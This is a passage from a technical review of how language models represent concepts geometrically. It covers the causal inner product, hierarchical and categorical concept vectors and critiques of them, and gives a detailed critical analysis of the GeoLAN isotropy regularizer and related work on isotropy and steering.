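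This inner product doesn't depend on the coordinates. If we multiply the output vectors by $A$, their covariance becomes $A\,\mathrm{Cov}(g)A^{T}$, and the extra matrices cancel again. The angle between gender and language is therefore 90 degrees in both versions of the example.

However, the assumption does not determine a unique inner product. In a space with $d$ dimensions, it leaves $d$ numbers free, which amount to the lengths of $d$ basic concepts. Park and colleagues choose the simplest values and say that they have no principle for the choice.

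Like Fisher's discriminant, the steering formula multiplies a vector by an inverse covariance. Fisher's discriminant uses the covariance of the activations to convert a displacement into a detector. The steering formula, which comes from the causal inner product, uses the covariance of the output word vectors to do the reverse.

### Tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested these ideas on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, including verb endings, gender, capitalization and translation between languages. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs. They estimated each concept's direction by averaging the differences between the words in its pairs, leaving out one pair at a time, and checked whether the omitted pair's difference pointed the same way. For 26 concepts, the omitted pairs aligned with the direction much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the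 relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

Under the causal inner product, most of the 27 directions were nearly at right angles to one another. The exceptions mostly made sense. Verb concepts overlapped with one another, as did the language pairs. Capitalization overlapped with every language pair except French–Spanish, perhaps because those two languages have similar capitalization rules.

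Some of the overlap is automatic, though, because the pairs "accept, accepts" and "accept, accepted" share a word. Even if all three words had vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, the two pairs' difference vectors would have a cosine of 0.5.

The French-to-Spanish direction also separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the gender direction did not. In a steering test, adding a multiple of $\lambda_W$ for gender to the final activation of "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen" at strength 0.2. At 0.4, "king" had dropped out of the top five. Steering raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but did not change the odds of "King" over "king".

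The steering test is another check on the angles between output vectors, so its result is not fully independent of the others. Adding $\alpha\lambda_W$ to the final activation changes the log-odds of "King" over "king" by exactly $\alpha\lambda_W\cdot(g(\text{King})-g(\text{king}))$, regardless of the text. The test provides no evidence about the computation in earlier layers, which Park and colleagues say they do not address.

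The method is also limited to concepts that pairs of single tokens can express. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into two tokens, so the word has no output vector of its own. Lee and colleagues point out that counterfactual pairs do not extend naturally to features such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which has no obvious opposite.

### Categories and hierarchies

The concept "is an animal" has no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to such concepts by giving each one a vector with a definite length. After the output word vectors are whitened, their dot product with the animal vector should be about the same for all animals and about zero for all other words.

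This makes a prediction about hierarchies. Going from "animal" to "mammal" makes a description more specific, but doesn't make it any more or less about an animal. The step between the two vectors should therefore be at right angles to the animal vector:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

For example, "animal" could be (2, 0), "mammal" (2, 1) and "bird" (2, −1). Each subtype keeps the 2 that marks an animal and differs only in the second coordinate.

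A category with several values, such as mammal, bird and fish, corresponds to a polytope, a shape whose corners are the vectors for those values. Three values form a triangle, and four form a tetrahedron. The researchers estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that organizes English words by meaning, and report that Gemma and LLaMA-3 fit the theory.

### Would meaningless categories do the same?

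In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that these patterns appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. They reran the published code on three kinds of control. The first was a set of emotion words. Words for joy should score negatively on the sadness axis because joy and sadness are opposites, but their scores were spread around zero. The second was a set of nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", which produced the same right angles and polytopes as real categories. The third replaced the trained output vectors with random ones, and the animal categories still showed the same geometry.

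They explain this with a case in which the space has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, so whitening can put all the output vectors at right angles to one another. Suppose the vocabulary is the letters a to f. Call a, b and c "bleggs", make a the only "lant", and use the average vector of each group as its concept vector. The blegg vector is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and the lant vector is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The lant vector minus the blegg vector is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0). Its dot product with the blegg vector is zero, so the two are at right angles, as predicted, even though the hierarchy is invented.

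Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the vectors exactly perpendicular. But random vectors in $d$ dimensions have cosines that average zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. LLaMA-2's output vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so the standard deviation is about 0.016. We would therefore expect a near-zero cosine between two concepts even if their directions were random.

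The polytopes are even easier to get by chance. Four random points in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always form a tetrahedron, and a fifth will almost certainly fall outside it.

A reader commenting below the post questions one of the plots that the critique copied. The mammal words also help define the animal vector, so they land in the expected corner more or less by construction, as do the nonsense words. The reader adds that the original code seems to remove the animal component from the vertical axis, which would make the axes perpendicular whatever the data. If so, the plot can't distinguish a real hierarchy from a false one, and neither side should rely on it.

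The objection is convincing for the right angles and the polytopes, which are not evidence that a model has learned a hierarchy. But it doesn't affect the LLaMA-2 test with omitted word pairs. If the output vectors were random, the difference between "actor" and "actress" would not align with the average difference of other gender pairs, and the failure of "bus" and "seats" to align shows that alignment is not automatic.

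### Hierarchies inside the model

Newer evidence for hierarchies comes from the middle layers and doesn't depend on whitening. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia in four Llama and Qwen3 models. They allowed names several tokens long and kept only the relations that a model had already learned.

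For a prompt such as "Osaka is part of", they approximated the model's computation by a linear map from the activation for "Osaka" to the activation for "Japan". They fitted a separate map for each level of each hierarchy. Running a map backwards gave a vector for each parent, such as "part of Japan". To test detection, they assigned each name to the parent whose vector had the largest dot product with the name's activation. To test steering, they changed a name's activations by subtracting one parent's vector and adding another's, for example replacing "part of France" with "part of Germany" in the activations for "Paris". They counted the intervention as successful if the new parent became more likely than the old one.

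The training and test examples came from different branches. For places, the researchers trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. The table shows the success rates on Llama-3.1-8B, with an ordinary linear classifier for comparison.

| Hierarchy | Detection, linear map | Detection, classifier | Steering, linear map | Steering, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
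| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Organizations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

The linear map did better than the classifier throughout, even though the classifier's training data included some of the test examples. Averages of the activations for each parent's members did worse than both, including at steering. On AxBench, by contrast, the difference in means had steered better than linear probes. Steering was less reliable in the largest model, Qwen3-14B, with success rates between 0.12 and 0.55 on a set of examples that all four models got right.

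The maps needed only about 150 to 250 dimensions out of several thousand. Different hierarchies lay in different subspaces but were arranged similarly within them. These results are good evidence that models encode hierarchies linearly and use them in their predictions. They do not show that refinements are at right angles, because none of the tests depended on that.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* describes hierarchies without requiring right angles. It argues that Park and colleagues treat a category as a list of its members and ignore the attributes that define it. Instead, it gives each attribute a direction and a threshold, and defines a concept as the region where all its attributes are present. For example, a bird might be defined as anything that has feathers, lays eggs and can fly, and an eagle as a bird that can also hunt. The extra attribute narrows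 the region, so the eagle region lies inside the bird region.

### Moving concepts between languages

If the causal inner product captures something about meaning, it might help translate concept directions from one language to another. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) set out to confirm this in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* but got a negative result.

The plain method finds the rotation that best matches the source language's vectors to the target language's, then applies it to a concept direction. The causal version first whitens each language's space with a matrix computed from that language's output words, then finds the rotation and reverses the whitening. Each method's score is the cosine between the translated direction and the one measured in the target language.

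Whitening could help simply by shrinking the directions of high variance, whatever those directions represent. To test whether the particular directions matter, the researchers built fake covariance matrices with the real eigenvalues (the variances along a set of perpendicular directions) but random eigenvectors (the directions themselves). They ran this test, which they call a matched-spectrum test, on all 68 combinations of 17 models and 4 language pairs.

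| Matrix used for whitening | Cases in which it beat the plain method | Average gain in cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 50.3% | 0.0009 |
| Random eigenvectors | 51.0% | 0.0010 |

The difference between the two kinds of whitening is well within chance (p = 0.95). Acharya and colleagues attribute any benefit of whitening to the eigenvalues alone. But the gain was only 0.001, so the main result is that neither kind helped.

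This result is weak evidence about the original theory. Park and colleagues subtract the average word vector and use the whole vocabulary. Acharya and colleagues compute a separate matrix from each language's words and do not subtract the average, although they attribute their form to the earlier paper. They also tested only transfer between languages, and a causal inner product could fail at that but still identify good steering directions within one language.

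### Concepts in low-variance directions

Acharya and colleagues noticed that concept directions in the activations tend to align with the eigenvectors along which the output words vary least. For each direction, they added eigenvectors from highest variance to lowest until these accounted for half of the direction's squared length, then measured the share of the total variance covered. That share averaged 93 per cent for differences in means and 76 per cent for random directions.

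The pattern does not hold in two small Llama models, which showed almost no gap, or in OLMoE-1B-7B, where the concept directions aligned with high-variance directions more than random ones did (62 compared with 74 per cent). The paper still counts all 17 models as examples, because a second score was negative for every one. But random directions also get a negative score. In Qwen2.5-3B, for instance, directions from linear probes scored −0.185 and random ones −0.175, so the probe result adds little support for the pattern in that model.

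Differences between output vectors showed the opposite pattern. In the four models tested, differences such as "queen" minus "king" were weighted toward high-variance directions, while differences between random words were not. This is roughly what we would expect from the steering formula of Park and colleagues, which multiplies by the inverse covariance. That divides each component by its variance, shrinking the high-variance part of an output direction and enlarging the rest. However, Acharya and colleagues did not test whether the formula predicts the activation directions themselves.

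They suggest that high-variance directions encode grammar, so concepts encoded in other directions can change without disturbing it. In six of eight models, a part-of-speech classifier did better on the top tenth of the eigenvectors than on the bottom tenth, but only by 2 to 5 percentage points. In the other two, both Qwen2.5 models, it did better on the bottom tenth.

The steering evidence is mixed too. The researchers split concept vectors into high-variance and low-variance parts, steered with each, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. On Gemma-2-2B, steering with the high-variance part raised perplexity by 4.8 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for the low-variance part. Two Llama models also showed a gap, but Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B did not. The researchers chose which steering strengths to report after seeing all the results. Some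 gap is also expected, because moving along a direction in which the output words barely differ has little effect on their relative scores.

### Which claims survive a change of coordinates

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, apply the invariance argument to interpretability methods in general. A group, in mathematics, is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. Yao and colleagues ask researchers to state which group of transformations they regard as mere changes of description, because the answer determines which findings can be about the model. The fewer changes a finding survives, the more it depends on the coordinates:

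| Change of coordinates | What survives |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, with or without a shift | Parallel differences, the dimension of a subspace, whether one subspace contains another |
| Only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling | All of the above, plus angles between directions, principal components and nearest neighbours |
| Only rotations, reflections and shifts | All of the above, plus lengths, distances, steering strength and the reconstruction error of an SAE |

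Stretching the activations changes the error that an SAE minimises, so the SAE may learn different features. The regions of the lattice hypothesis can still be defined after stretching, because a threshold on a dot product can always be rewritten in the new coordinates.

Probes and steering vectors also transform differently when we multiply the activations by a matrix $B$. A steering vector $v$ becomes $Bv$, but a probe $w$ has to become $B^{-T}w$ to give the same readings. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, so it is easy to steer with a probe's weights or take the cosine between a probe and a steering vector. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning one into the other works in all coordinate systems. The conversion requires an inner product, which the researcher has to choose.

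The causal inner product makes this choice explicit, and its angles are unchanged by any invertible change of coordinates because the covariance changes along with the vectors. The same is true of the covariance-weighted cosine that Ying and colleagues used for truth probes. But this invariance does not make an angle informative, since the invented bleggs and lants pass that test too. Yao and colleagues say that making the inner product explicit turns the dispute with Golechha and colleagues into a precise question about which inner product supports the claim of orthogonality.

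Attention layers allow some of these changes of coordinates without any change in what the model does. An attention layer compares positions by taking the dot product of a "query" vector from one and a "key" vector from another. Changing the model's weights to multiply all queries by a matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves every dot product the same, but can change the cosine between two keys. The usual way of encoding word positions restricts these changes, but not enough to determine the cosines. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by deleting keys according to their cosines and so could delete different keys from two versions of the same model. These coordinate changes do not affect the activations between layers, so they do not rule out claims about angles there.

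One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the angles in it are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this but reply that anyone drawing a more general conclusion from those angles must first show that the angles are stable across random seeds and training runs.

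## Training a model to spread out its representations: GeoLAN

The causal inner product changes how researchers measure the geometry of a finished model. Pan and Woodard (2026), in *GeoLAN*, instead try to improve the geometry during training by adding two terms to the language model's loss. One is meant to spread the activations evenly over all directions, and the other to make the attention layers mix information in more varied ways. They argue that anisotropy and superposition force different concepts to share directions, so concepts should be easier to separate in a model that uses its whole space.

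GeoLAN doesn't output concept directions. Someone would still have to find them afterwards with a probe or another method, and GeoLAN could at most make that search easier.

### Tokens as tubes

The theory uses ideas from the Kakeya problem, which is to find how small a region can be if a needle of length 1 fits inside it in every direction. In the plane, the region can have zero area, because the needle's positions can overlap heavily. The Kakeya conjecture is that the region must still have the full dimension of the space, and Wang and Zahl published a proof for three dimensions in 2025. Mathematicians study the problem by thickening each needle into a thin tube. They prove their theorems under conditions, called Wolff axioms, that limit how many tubes can lie in the same small region.

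Pan and Woodard treat each token as a moving needle. Its activation changes from layer to layer and so traces a path through activation space. The token's tube contains every point within a distance $\delta$ of that path. Their first condition limits how many tubes can lie in any convex region $W$:

$$\#\{\text{tubes inside } W\} \le C_A\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Vol}(W)}{\delta^{d-1}}\cdot N^{\epsilon}$$

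Here $N$ is the number of tokens, $d$ is the dimension of the space and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. If many tokens crowd into a narrow cone, the condition holds only for a large constant $C_A$. The second condition limits how much the number of query vectors in a region can vary between attention heads, the units that work in parallel inside each attention layer. A model is "$K$-sticky" if it meets both conditions with the constant $K$ at every layer, and the ideal $K$ is 1.

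The connection to the Kakeya theorem is only an analogy. The theorem concerns straight needles, and the 2025 proof covers three dimensions. Token paths bend through thousands of dimensions, so any guarantee for language models needs its own proof.

### The two losses

Nobody can check every convex region during training, so Pan and Woodard use two substitutes that gradient descent can minimise.

The first loss rescales every activation to length 1, giving $\hat z$. It then picks random directions $u$ and measures how much the activations vary along each of them. If the activations spread evenly, the variance is $1/d$ in every direction, so the loss is the average squared deviation from that value:

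$$L_{CW} = \mathbb{E}_u\Big[\big(\mathrm{Var}(\hat z\cdot u) - \tfrac{1}{d}\big)^2\Big]$$

In practice, GeoLAN averages over 64 random directions per batch. For example, suppose equal numbers of tokens lie at the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the plane. The variance is 1/2 in every direction, so the loss is 0. If all the tokens lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) instead, the variance is 1 along the horizontal axis and 0 along the vertical, and the loss is 1/8.

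The second loss concerns the attention matrix of each head, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. If a head gives all its weight to the first token from every position, only one singular value is above zero. Dividing the singular values by their sum gives shares $\tilde\sigma_j$, and the spectral entropy measures how even the shares are:

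$$H = -\sum_j \tilde\sigma_j\log\tilde\sigma_j, \qquad L_{Attn} = \sum_{\text{heads}}(\log d_k - H)^2$$

where $d_k$ is the number of coordinates that each head works with. Two equal singular values give an entropy of log 2 = 0.69, the values 3 and 1 give 0.56, and a single non-zero value gives 0.

The full training loss adds both terms, summed over the layers, to the ordinary language-model loss:

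$$L = L_{LM} + 0.001\sum_l L_{CW}^{(l)} + 0.01\sum_l L_{Attn}^{(l)}$$

Both weights start at zero and rise to these values over the first 500 steps. The extra calculations slow training by 15 to 20 per cent.

The first loss rewards isotropy, but even if training drove it to zero, the concepts could still overlap in superposition. For example, Elhage and colleagues found five concepts arranged as a pentagon in a plane. If each concept is present on a fifth of the tokens, the variance is 1/2 in every direction, so the loss is zero, but neighbouring concepts still interfere.

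The first loss also can't single out a particular set of directions, because rotating all the activations leaves it unchanged. GeoLAN has no equivalent of the second step in Liu and Han's ICA, which determines a rotation.

### The size of the losses

Pan and Woodard derive an identity that shows how large the first loss can get. Write $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the rescaled activations and suppose that they average to zero. Then

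$$L_{CW} = \frac{2}{d(d+2)}\,\lVert\Sigma - I/d\rVert_F^2$$

where the last factor is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. The activations have length 1, so their variances add up to 1 and this factor is always below 1. The loss is therefore always below $2/(d(d+2))$. In Llama-3-8B, $d$ is 4,096, and the limit is 0.00000012, or $1.2\times10^{-7}$.

The loss is this small because almost every random direction in a space with so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the few directions that contain the variance. The deviations in the loss are mostly on the order of $1/d$, so their squares are on the order of $1/d^2$. If every token pointed in the same direction, the variance would be 0 along every $u$ and the loss would be $1/d^2$, about half the limit.

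The weight of 0.001 reduces the limit to $1.2\times10^{-10}$ per layer, or about $4\times10^{-9}$ across all layers. By comparison, a model that gives each correct next token a probability of 10 per cent has a language-model loss of 2.3. The gradient, which gradient descent uses to update the model, contains the same tiny factor. AdamW, the optimizer that Pan and Woodard used, does not correct the imbalance, because it rescales the combined gradient and not each term separately. If the code follows the published formula, the first loss should have had practically no influence on training.

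The attention loss, by contrast, can be too large. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and each head uses 128 coordinates, so the target entropy is log 128 = 4.85. A head that attends only to the first token has an entropy of 0 and adds 4.85² = 23.5 to the loss, or 0.235 after weighting. That is about two billion times the maximum the first loss can add at any layer. If the entropy of each of the 1,024 heads differed from the target by only 0.5, their weighted total would be 2.56, more than the language-model loss in the example.

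The target entropy of 4.85 is also odd because it is below the maximum possible. The models read 2,048 tokens at a time, so an attention matrix can have 2,048 singular values and an entropy of up to log 2048 = 7.62. A head in which each token attends only to itself reaches this maximum, and the formula then adds a penalty of (7.62 − 4.85)² = 7.7. The paper's appendix writes the target as $\log r$ for $r$ singular values, which would avoid this penalty if $r$ is 2,048. It isn't clear which version the experiments used.

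Training with one loss at a time, called an ablation, would show which of them matters. The preprint contains no ablation, no values of either loss during training and no link to code. The conference listing for Pan and Woodard's paper has no code either. Without the loss values or code, readers can't tell whether the experiments rescaled the first loss. Multiplying it by $d(d+2)/2$ would have put it on a scale from 0 to 1.

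So far, GeoLAN seems to be mainly an attention regularizer. This matters for the results because the paper credits the first loss with making the activations more even.

### What the theorem proves

According to the central theorem, the activation space of a $K$-sticky model splits into regions called grains, with each token's tube inside a single grain. Different grains are supposed to be nearly orthogonal, with an overlap of order $1/K$. A linear probe should then read each grain's concept with little interference from the others, and small changes to the input should change the output only a little.

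The proof defines the grains as the connected components, or separate pieces, of the set of points covered by at least one tube. Two connected components never overlap, whatever the model and however it was trained. This step doesn't use the conditions against clustering, and Pan and Woodard write that the bound on the overlap holds "trivially".

Not overlapping is also a much weaker condition than being orthogonal. Suppose one token stays at (10, 0) in every layer and another at (10, 3). With a tube radius of 1, the tubes don't touch, so there are two grains. But the angle between the two activations is only 17 degrees, so they lie in the kind of narrow cone that GeoLAN is supposed to prevent. With a radius of 2, the tubes overlap and there is only one grain, so the number of grains depends on the radius the researcher chooses.

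The guarantee about linear probes needs real orthogonality, so the proof assumes it. It gives each grain a subspace, such as the span of the grain's main directions, and writes $P_j$ for the projection onto the subspace of grain $j$. It then assumes that $\lVert P_pP_q\rVert \le 1/K$ for any two grains, which means that the cosine between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other is at most $1/K$. It also assumes that the concept is a linear function of the activation's component in its own grain. Given all this, the probe's error is at most

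$$\frac{\lVert w_j\rVert}{K}\sum_{q\neq j}\lVert P_q x\rVert$$

where $w_j$ is the probe and $x$ is the activation. The calculation is correct, but it starts from nearly orthogonal subspaces and linear concepts, which are what the theorem was supposed to deliver.

The proof also assumes that every activation equals the sum of its projections onto the subspaces. This is stronger than it looks, because it forces the subspaces to be exactly perpendicular. If a vector lies in one of the subspaces, its projection there is the vector itself, so its projections onto the others must add up to zero. The dot product of the vector with each of these other projections is that projection's squared length. These squared lengths must also add up to zero, so every one of the projections is zero. The assumption therefore rules out superposition between grains, since it makes the interference zero and allows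 no more grains than dimensions.

The bound also varies with $K$ in the wrong direction. A lower $K$ is supposed to mean a better model, with 1 as the ideal, but $1/K$ is largest when $K$ is 1. The condition on the projections then requires only that a cosine be at most 1, which is always true.

One of the supporting results does connect the first loss to clustering. If the activations average to zero and the loss is at most $\eta$, the share of tokens within an angle $\Delta$ of any direction is at most

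$$\frac{1/d + \sqrt{d(d+2)\,\eta/2}}{\cos^2\Delta}$$

The loss would have to fall to about $7\times10^{-10}$ to guarantee that no more than 10 per cent of the tokens in Llama-3-8B lie within 30 degrees of any one direction. The paper doesn't report whether it fell that far. The result also assumes that the tokens average to zero. Tokens in a narrow cone don't, so the result doesn't cover the main case it was meant for.

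### The experiments

Pan and Woodard tested GeoLAN on Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters and on Llama-3-8B. They continued training the released versions on 10 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web text, and ran each condition four times with different random seeds.

The paper compares GeoLAN with a baseline trained on the ordinary loss and a control that also used weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks a model's weights during training. GeoLAN used no weight decay, so it differs from the baseline only in its two new losses, but from the control in weight decay as well. The baseline comparison therefore better isolates the effect of the new losses, although the paper mostly emphasises the control.

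The researchers measured anisotropy as the share of variance in the ten directions with the most variance, so a lower share means a more even spread. They measured capability with 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The table gives GeoLAN's difference from each condition in percentage points, with the p-value in brackets.

| Model | Top-ten variance share, against baseline | Against control | MMLU accuracy, against baseline | Against control |
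|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | +0.47 (0.17) | −0.03 (0.90) | +0.40 (0.46) | +0.55 (0.40) |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.48 (0.20) | −0.54 (0.19) | +0.75 (0.20) | +0.75 (0.17) |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.63 (0.03) | −0.74 (0.22) | −0.40 (0.42) | +0.15 (0.78) |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.90 (0.88) | −0.19 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.08) | −0.80 (0.07) |

The Llama result is the paper's main evidence. The text describes a statistically significant reduction relative to the control, with p = 0.027 and an effect size of −1.33 (Cohen's $d$, a difference divided by the standard deviation across runs). The effect size is from that comparison, but the p-value is from the comparison with the baseline. The correct p-value for the control is 0.22, which is not significant.

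The change is also very small. In Llama's final layer, the top ten directions held 32.5 per cent of the variance in the baseline, 32.7 per cent in the control and 32.4 per cent with GeoLAN. The paper describes GeoLAN as having transformed "a collapsed cone into a sphere", but in a sphere all 4,096 directions would share the variance evenly, and any ten would hold 0.24 per cent.

The evidence that concepts became easier to find is weaker still. It comes from a score called PCA probe efficiency, which is meant to show how few principal components can capture the meaningful variation. Llama's score was 504.0 in the baseline, 503.8 in the control and 504.2 with GeoLAN. The paper treats the higher score as better and reports a "markedly reduced number of components". But the difference is less than 0.1 per cent, and if the score counts components, Llama needed slightly more with GeoLAN.

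Llama's directions also became slightly less reproducible. The average cosine between the principal components of runs with different seeds was 0.622 with GeoLAN, compared with 0.633 in the baseline and 0.630 in the control. The paper calls this measure grain stability, although principal components are not the connected components of the theorem. It attributes the drop to the fact that a more even space can be rotated freely, so each run settles on a different orientation. The reasoning is sound, since principal components are distinguished by differences in variance and a perfectly even space has none. This creates a tension in the whole approach, because a more even variance gives researchers less help in finding the same direction in every run.

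Results for the other models were mixed. In the smallest, the final layer became less even, as the top-ten share rose from 84.6 to 85.3 per cent, but the change was not significant (p = 0.14). Pan and Woodard conclude that small models need superposition and that isotropy interferes with it. However, the pentagon shows that the two don't have to conflict, and the loss had so little influence on training that it is unlikely to have caused such a conflict.

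The 4-billion-parameter model gave consistent answers to reworded versions of about 4 more of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (p = 0.05 against either condition). The researchers compare this to a gyroscope that keeps the model's reasoning upright. However, the consistency of the model's activations under paraphrase fell slightly.

The main result for the 12-billion-parameter model is on a bias test called CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs that differ in whether they express a stereotype. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher likelihood to the stereotypical sentence. GeoLAN's score was 66.8 per cent, which is 0.65 percentage points below the baseline (p = 0.0065) and 0.45 points below the control (p = 0.24). The paper presents this as direct evidence that anisotropy is related to bias. But this model's activations hardly became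 more even. The top ten directions still held about 98 per cent of the variance in its final layer. A second bias test, BBQ, showed no change.

The paper reports about 170 p-values without correcting for the number of tests. If none of the conditions differed, we would expect eight or nine to fall below 0.05 by chance. Only about seven do, and some of those compare the baseline with the control, so they don't test GeoLAN. The bias result would not be significant after a standard correction.

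Pan and Woodard also interpret the results as showing that GeoLAN suits models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, harms smaller ones and makes larger ones somewhat less accurate. However, the best result comes from the only Llama model, whose variance was far less concentrated than that of any Gemma model before GeoLAN had any effect. Its better result could therefore be due to its model family rather than its size.

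The researchers tried to test whether the grains affect the model's output. They added noise to MMLU prompts, copied grain activations from the clean prompts into the noisy ones, and checked whether the model recovered the correct answer. They report that accuracy on the noisy prompts was about the same with and without GeoLAN, and call this a "positive null result". This suggests that GeoLAN did no harm, but it isn't evidence that the grains affect the output.

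All these experiments compare GeoLAN with differently trained copies of the same model, not with concept directions from linear probes or sparse autoencoders (SAEs), even though the paper presents GeoLAN as an answer to the weaknesses of SAEs. A direct test would be to train the same kinds of probes and SAEs on the baseline and GeoLAN copies, then check whether the directions from the GeoLAN copy detect concepts better or steer with fewer side effects.

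### Does an even spread help?

GeoLAN assumes that an even spread is good for a model, and researchers have disagreed about this for years. Part of the difficulty is how to measure it. Cosine similarity depends on where the average activation lies, so Rudman and colleagues proposed IsoScore in 2022, which depends only on how evenly the variance is distributed. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ are the variances along the principal components, their formula reduces to

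$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{n-1}{d-1}, \qquad n = \frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

$n$ can be read as the effective number of directions in use. For the two groups of points with variances 4 and 1, $n$ is 25/17 = 1.47, so the IsoScore is 0.47. If the variances were equal, $n$ would be 2 and the score would be 1. The final layer of Llama-3-8B scored about 0.013 in all three of GeoLAN's conditions, or between 55 and 56 effective directions out of 4,096.

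Rudman and Eickhoff turned this score into a regularizer called I-STAR in 2024. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = L_{LM} + \lambda\,(1 - \text{IsoScore}^\star)$$

where IsoScore* is a version of the score that gradient descent can optimise. A positive $\lambda$ rewards an even spread and a negative one rewards an uneven spread. Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, report that Rudman and Eickhoff got better results with a negative $\lambda$ when they fine-tuned models that predict hidden words. In that setting, then, less isotropy helped. Meyer and Buys also cite five papers in which reducing these geometric faults improved performance and five in which it made no difference or did harm, with one paper on both lists.

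Meyer and Buys first measured nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 30 languages, from English to Wolof. In the final layer, languages with less training text had higher cosine similarities and lower IsoScores in every model, although the strength of the correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.95 in absolute value. Amharic was an outlier, which they attribute to its script, since all the other languages use the Latin alphabet.

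To find out whether the geometry causes poor performance, they continued training each model on each of ten African languages with three losses: the ordinary loss alone, the ordinary loss plus I-STAR with $\lambda = 1$, and the ordinary loss plus CosReg, an older penalty on the average cosine similarity between tokens. They applied each penalty only to the final layer, then tested the models on language inference, general knowledge and mathematics.

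Both penalties changed the geometry as intended. I-STAR's penalty, which ranges from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 1, raised the final-layer IsoScore of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.027, equivalent to about 110 more effective directions. GeoLAN's gain over the baseline in Llama-3-8B was about 0.0001. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differed, but it supports the calculation about GeoLAN's first loss.

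Performance hardly changed, though. Compared with ordinary continued training, I-STAR changed the average score by −0.2 to +0.1 percentage points, depending on the model, and CosReg by −0.2 to +0.4. Continued training alone had added as much as 3.3 points. CosReg did slightly better than ordinary training in four of the five models with at least 4 billion parameters, even though it left their IsoScores unchanged or a little lower. Meyer and Buys conclude that keeping individual tokens apart matters more than using all the dimensions evenly. They also tried negative values of $\lambda$ for I-STAR during tuning and found no benefit, so their results don't support Rudman and Eickhoff's preference for less isotropy either. An uneven spread looks more like a result of scarce training data than a cause of poor performance.

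Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) report a more positive result in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*. They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to predict which emoji belongs to a tweet. Accuracy on held-out tweets fell after about 10,000 steps without their geometric penalty but stayed stable with it. However, the penalty combines a term that encourages equal variances with one that pushes the averages of the labelled classes apart. The second term has little to do with isotropy and could explain the stable accuracy.

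Batra and colleagues also give a statistical reason to prefer an even spread. When a linear probe is trained on a limited number of examples, its weights have larger errors in directions where the activations vary less. If the activations have a variance of 4 along one direction and 1 along another, the error variance of the estimated weight is four times as large along the second. An even spread minimizes the largest of these errors, which should make the probe's direction more reliable. It doesn't necessarily improve predictions, because the large errors are in directions where the activations barely vary, so they have little effect on the result.

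Researchers can get the same statistical benefit without retraining the model by whitening the activations before they fit a probe. In the final layer, whitening can even be built into the model, because a matching change to the output word vectors keeps every probability the same, as in the example with "king" and "roi". This raises the layer's IsoScore to 1 without changing the model's behaviour, so a low score in the final layer can't by itself make a model perform badly. Training for isotropy could still help by changing what the model learns, but the experiments with I-STAR showed little sign of this, and GeoLAN's first loss was probably too weak to test it.

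## Building named concepts into the model: concept bottlenecks

Unlike GeoLAN, a concept bottleneck assigns each concept a direction before training starts. It is a layer in which each coordinate represents a named concept, such as "overpriced", and the concept's direction is that coordinate's axis. Training raises the coordinate when the text contains the concept. The next layer is linear, so a concept's contribution to the output is its coordinate multiplied by a weight.

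Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 for classifiers. It is harder to apply to language models, because nobody can label concepts by hand in hundreds of thousands of texts, and no list of concepts covers everything needed to write fluently. A coordinate can also encode information beyond the concept it is named after.

### A classifier with named coordinates

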